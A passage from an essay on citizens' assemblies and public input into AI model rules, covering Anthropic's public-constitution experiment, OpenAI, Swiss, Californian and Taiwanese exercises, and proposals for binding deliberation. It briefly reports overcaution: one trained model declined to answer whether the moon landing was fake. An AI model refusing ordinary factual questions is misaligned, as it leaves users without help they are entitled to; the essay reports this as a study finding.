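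This largely answers the complaint in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, that the method, though promising, is a kind of majority rule. The score protects a minority large enough for the software to recognise as a group, but it does much less for a minority spread across both groups. If a tenth of each group belonged to the same religion and all of them rejected a rule that everyone else accepted, the rule would still pass with a score of 0.81.

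The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's rules and took the public's top 95 so that the two lists would be comparable. They merged similar statements and rewrote each as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Those instructions were used in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. The model compares two answers to the same question and picks the one that better fits a principle. Training then rewards answers like the one it picked. The researchers trained one model on the public's list and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

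### What the public's rules did

About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and described good behaviour more often than it forbade bad behaviour.

Huang and colleagues found hardly any difference in ability between the public model and the model with Anthropic's rules. The public model scored 72.3 percent on a test of general knowledge, against 72.4 percent for the other, and 85.6 percent on school mathematics, against 85.2 percent. On a test that uses ambiguous situations to check whether a model falls back on stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. It also refused fewer questions that had a factual answer. Asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model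 declined to answer.

Human raters saw little difference in helpfulness. The other rating is harder to interpret because the paper calls it harmlessness in the text but harmfulness in the results table, which reverses its meaning. Whichever label is correct, the gap was 22 points on an Elo scale, the kind used in chess, so raters would pick the higher-scoring model about 53 percent of the time.

The experiment is good evidence that public rules need not make a model worse, but weaker evidence that the model followed them. Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly, and *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write such rules, noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows any particular principle. The public also never decided what should happen when two rules conflict. If a user asked for blunt medical facts, for example, honesty might conflict with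 kindness, and the model would have to choose between them.

Anthropic kept its own list instead of adopting the public's. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

### Newer experiments

In a more international exercise in 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge how models should answer difficult questions, then compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Their views mostly matched the Spec. OpenAI changed some rules where they differed, but it chose which changes to accept.

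In November 2025, EPFL's AI centre and the University of Geneva held an assembly on AI with 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland. The centre's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) combines the assembly's 20 proposals with a survey of 734 residents. Its *AI, good servant, bad master* describes heavy use of AI alongside serious worry about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy. People who depend on a product they distrust have little influence over it as customers, which is a good argument for giving them political influence.

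California instead opened its online programme, Engaged California, to every resident in May 2026. The California Governor's Office's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: making AI companies answer for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. An open invitation excludes nobody, but it attracts people who already care, and an organised campaign can enlist large numbers of its supporters to take part. The results are therefore better evidence of which concerns motivated people to take part than of what Californians as a whole think.

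All these exercises were advisory. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised to accept whatever the participants decided, and the Californian report will only "help guide" policy.

### Can deliberation bind anyone?

Whoever runs an exercise also decides its scope. Participants in the 2023 experiment could propose almost any rule for a chatbot's behaviour, but they could not vote on whether Anthropic should build a stronger one. The researchers rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing the written rules could not give the model a way to report anything. That was a reasonable technical judgement, but it also meant that the exercise, which was about how the model should talk, dropped a suggestion about what the company should build.

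Huang and colleagues reduced this problem by letting participants write their own statements and by publishing the votes and code, so critics can repeat the selection with a different cut-off. A better answer is to have someone other than the company set the agenda. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of laboratories and governments. It would consider the pace of frontier development, which the companies have not put to a vote.

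A global assembly would also answer the objection that Americans shouldn't write rules for a model that Kenyans use. If 1,000 seats were allocated by population, about 42 would go to Americans and seven to Kenyans. Under MacAskill's joint project, the United States would have 52 percent of the votes, and Kenya would have none unless it bought equity. Drawing the sample honestly would be hard in countries that punish criticism of the government, and interpreters would have to work in dozens of languages. National assemblies remain the better choice for national laws, but a global assembly would be one of the few fair ways to measure the public support that the Statement on Superintelligence requires before anyone lifts its proposed ban.

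Campaigners want to connect such assemblies to existing diplomacy. Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI* seeks a permanent place for citizen deliberation in international AI governance, and has sent recommendations for the UN's next Global Dialogue. Governments would then hear from citizens directly, though the Dialogue cannot make binding decisions.

Governments can ignore citizens' advice even after publicly promising to act on it. President Macron told a French citizens' convention on climate in 2019 that he would pass on its proposals "without filter", then rejected three of the 149 immediately, and his government weakened many others. Taiwan is a more encouraging case. In 2024 its government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and brought together about 450 people online to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. That summer,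 parliament passed a law requiring large platforms to verify who pays for advertisements. Audrey Tang, the minister responsible for the exercise, discusses these methods in an interview with Frazier in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026).

The platforms had to comply because legislators acted on the public's advice. A legislature could likewise require a frontier AI developer to hold an independently run assembly before making major changes to its model's rules. The developer would have to adopt the results or publish its reasons for refusing. Refusals would need a narrow exception for dangerous or illegal instructions, with someone outside the company deciding when it applies. OpenAI could accept such a rule voluntarily, as a first step towards the democratic processes Altman says he wants.

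A public model could be the first to follow rules set by a citizens' assembly. EPFL, which helps make Apertus and has already organised an assembly, could promise in advance that the next version will follow the rules a new assembly adopts, then publish tests of whether it does. The universities that make Apertus would not need a company's permission, and a mistake would do less damage there than in a frontier model with hundreds of millions of users.
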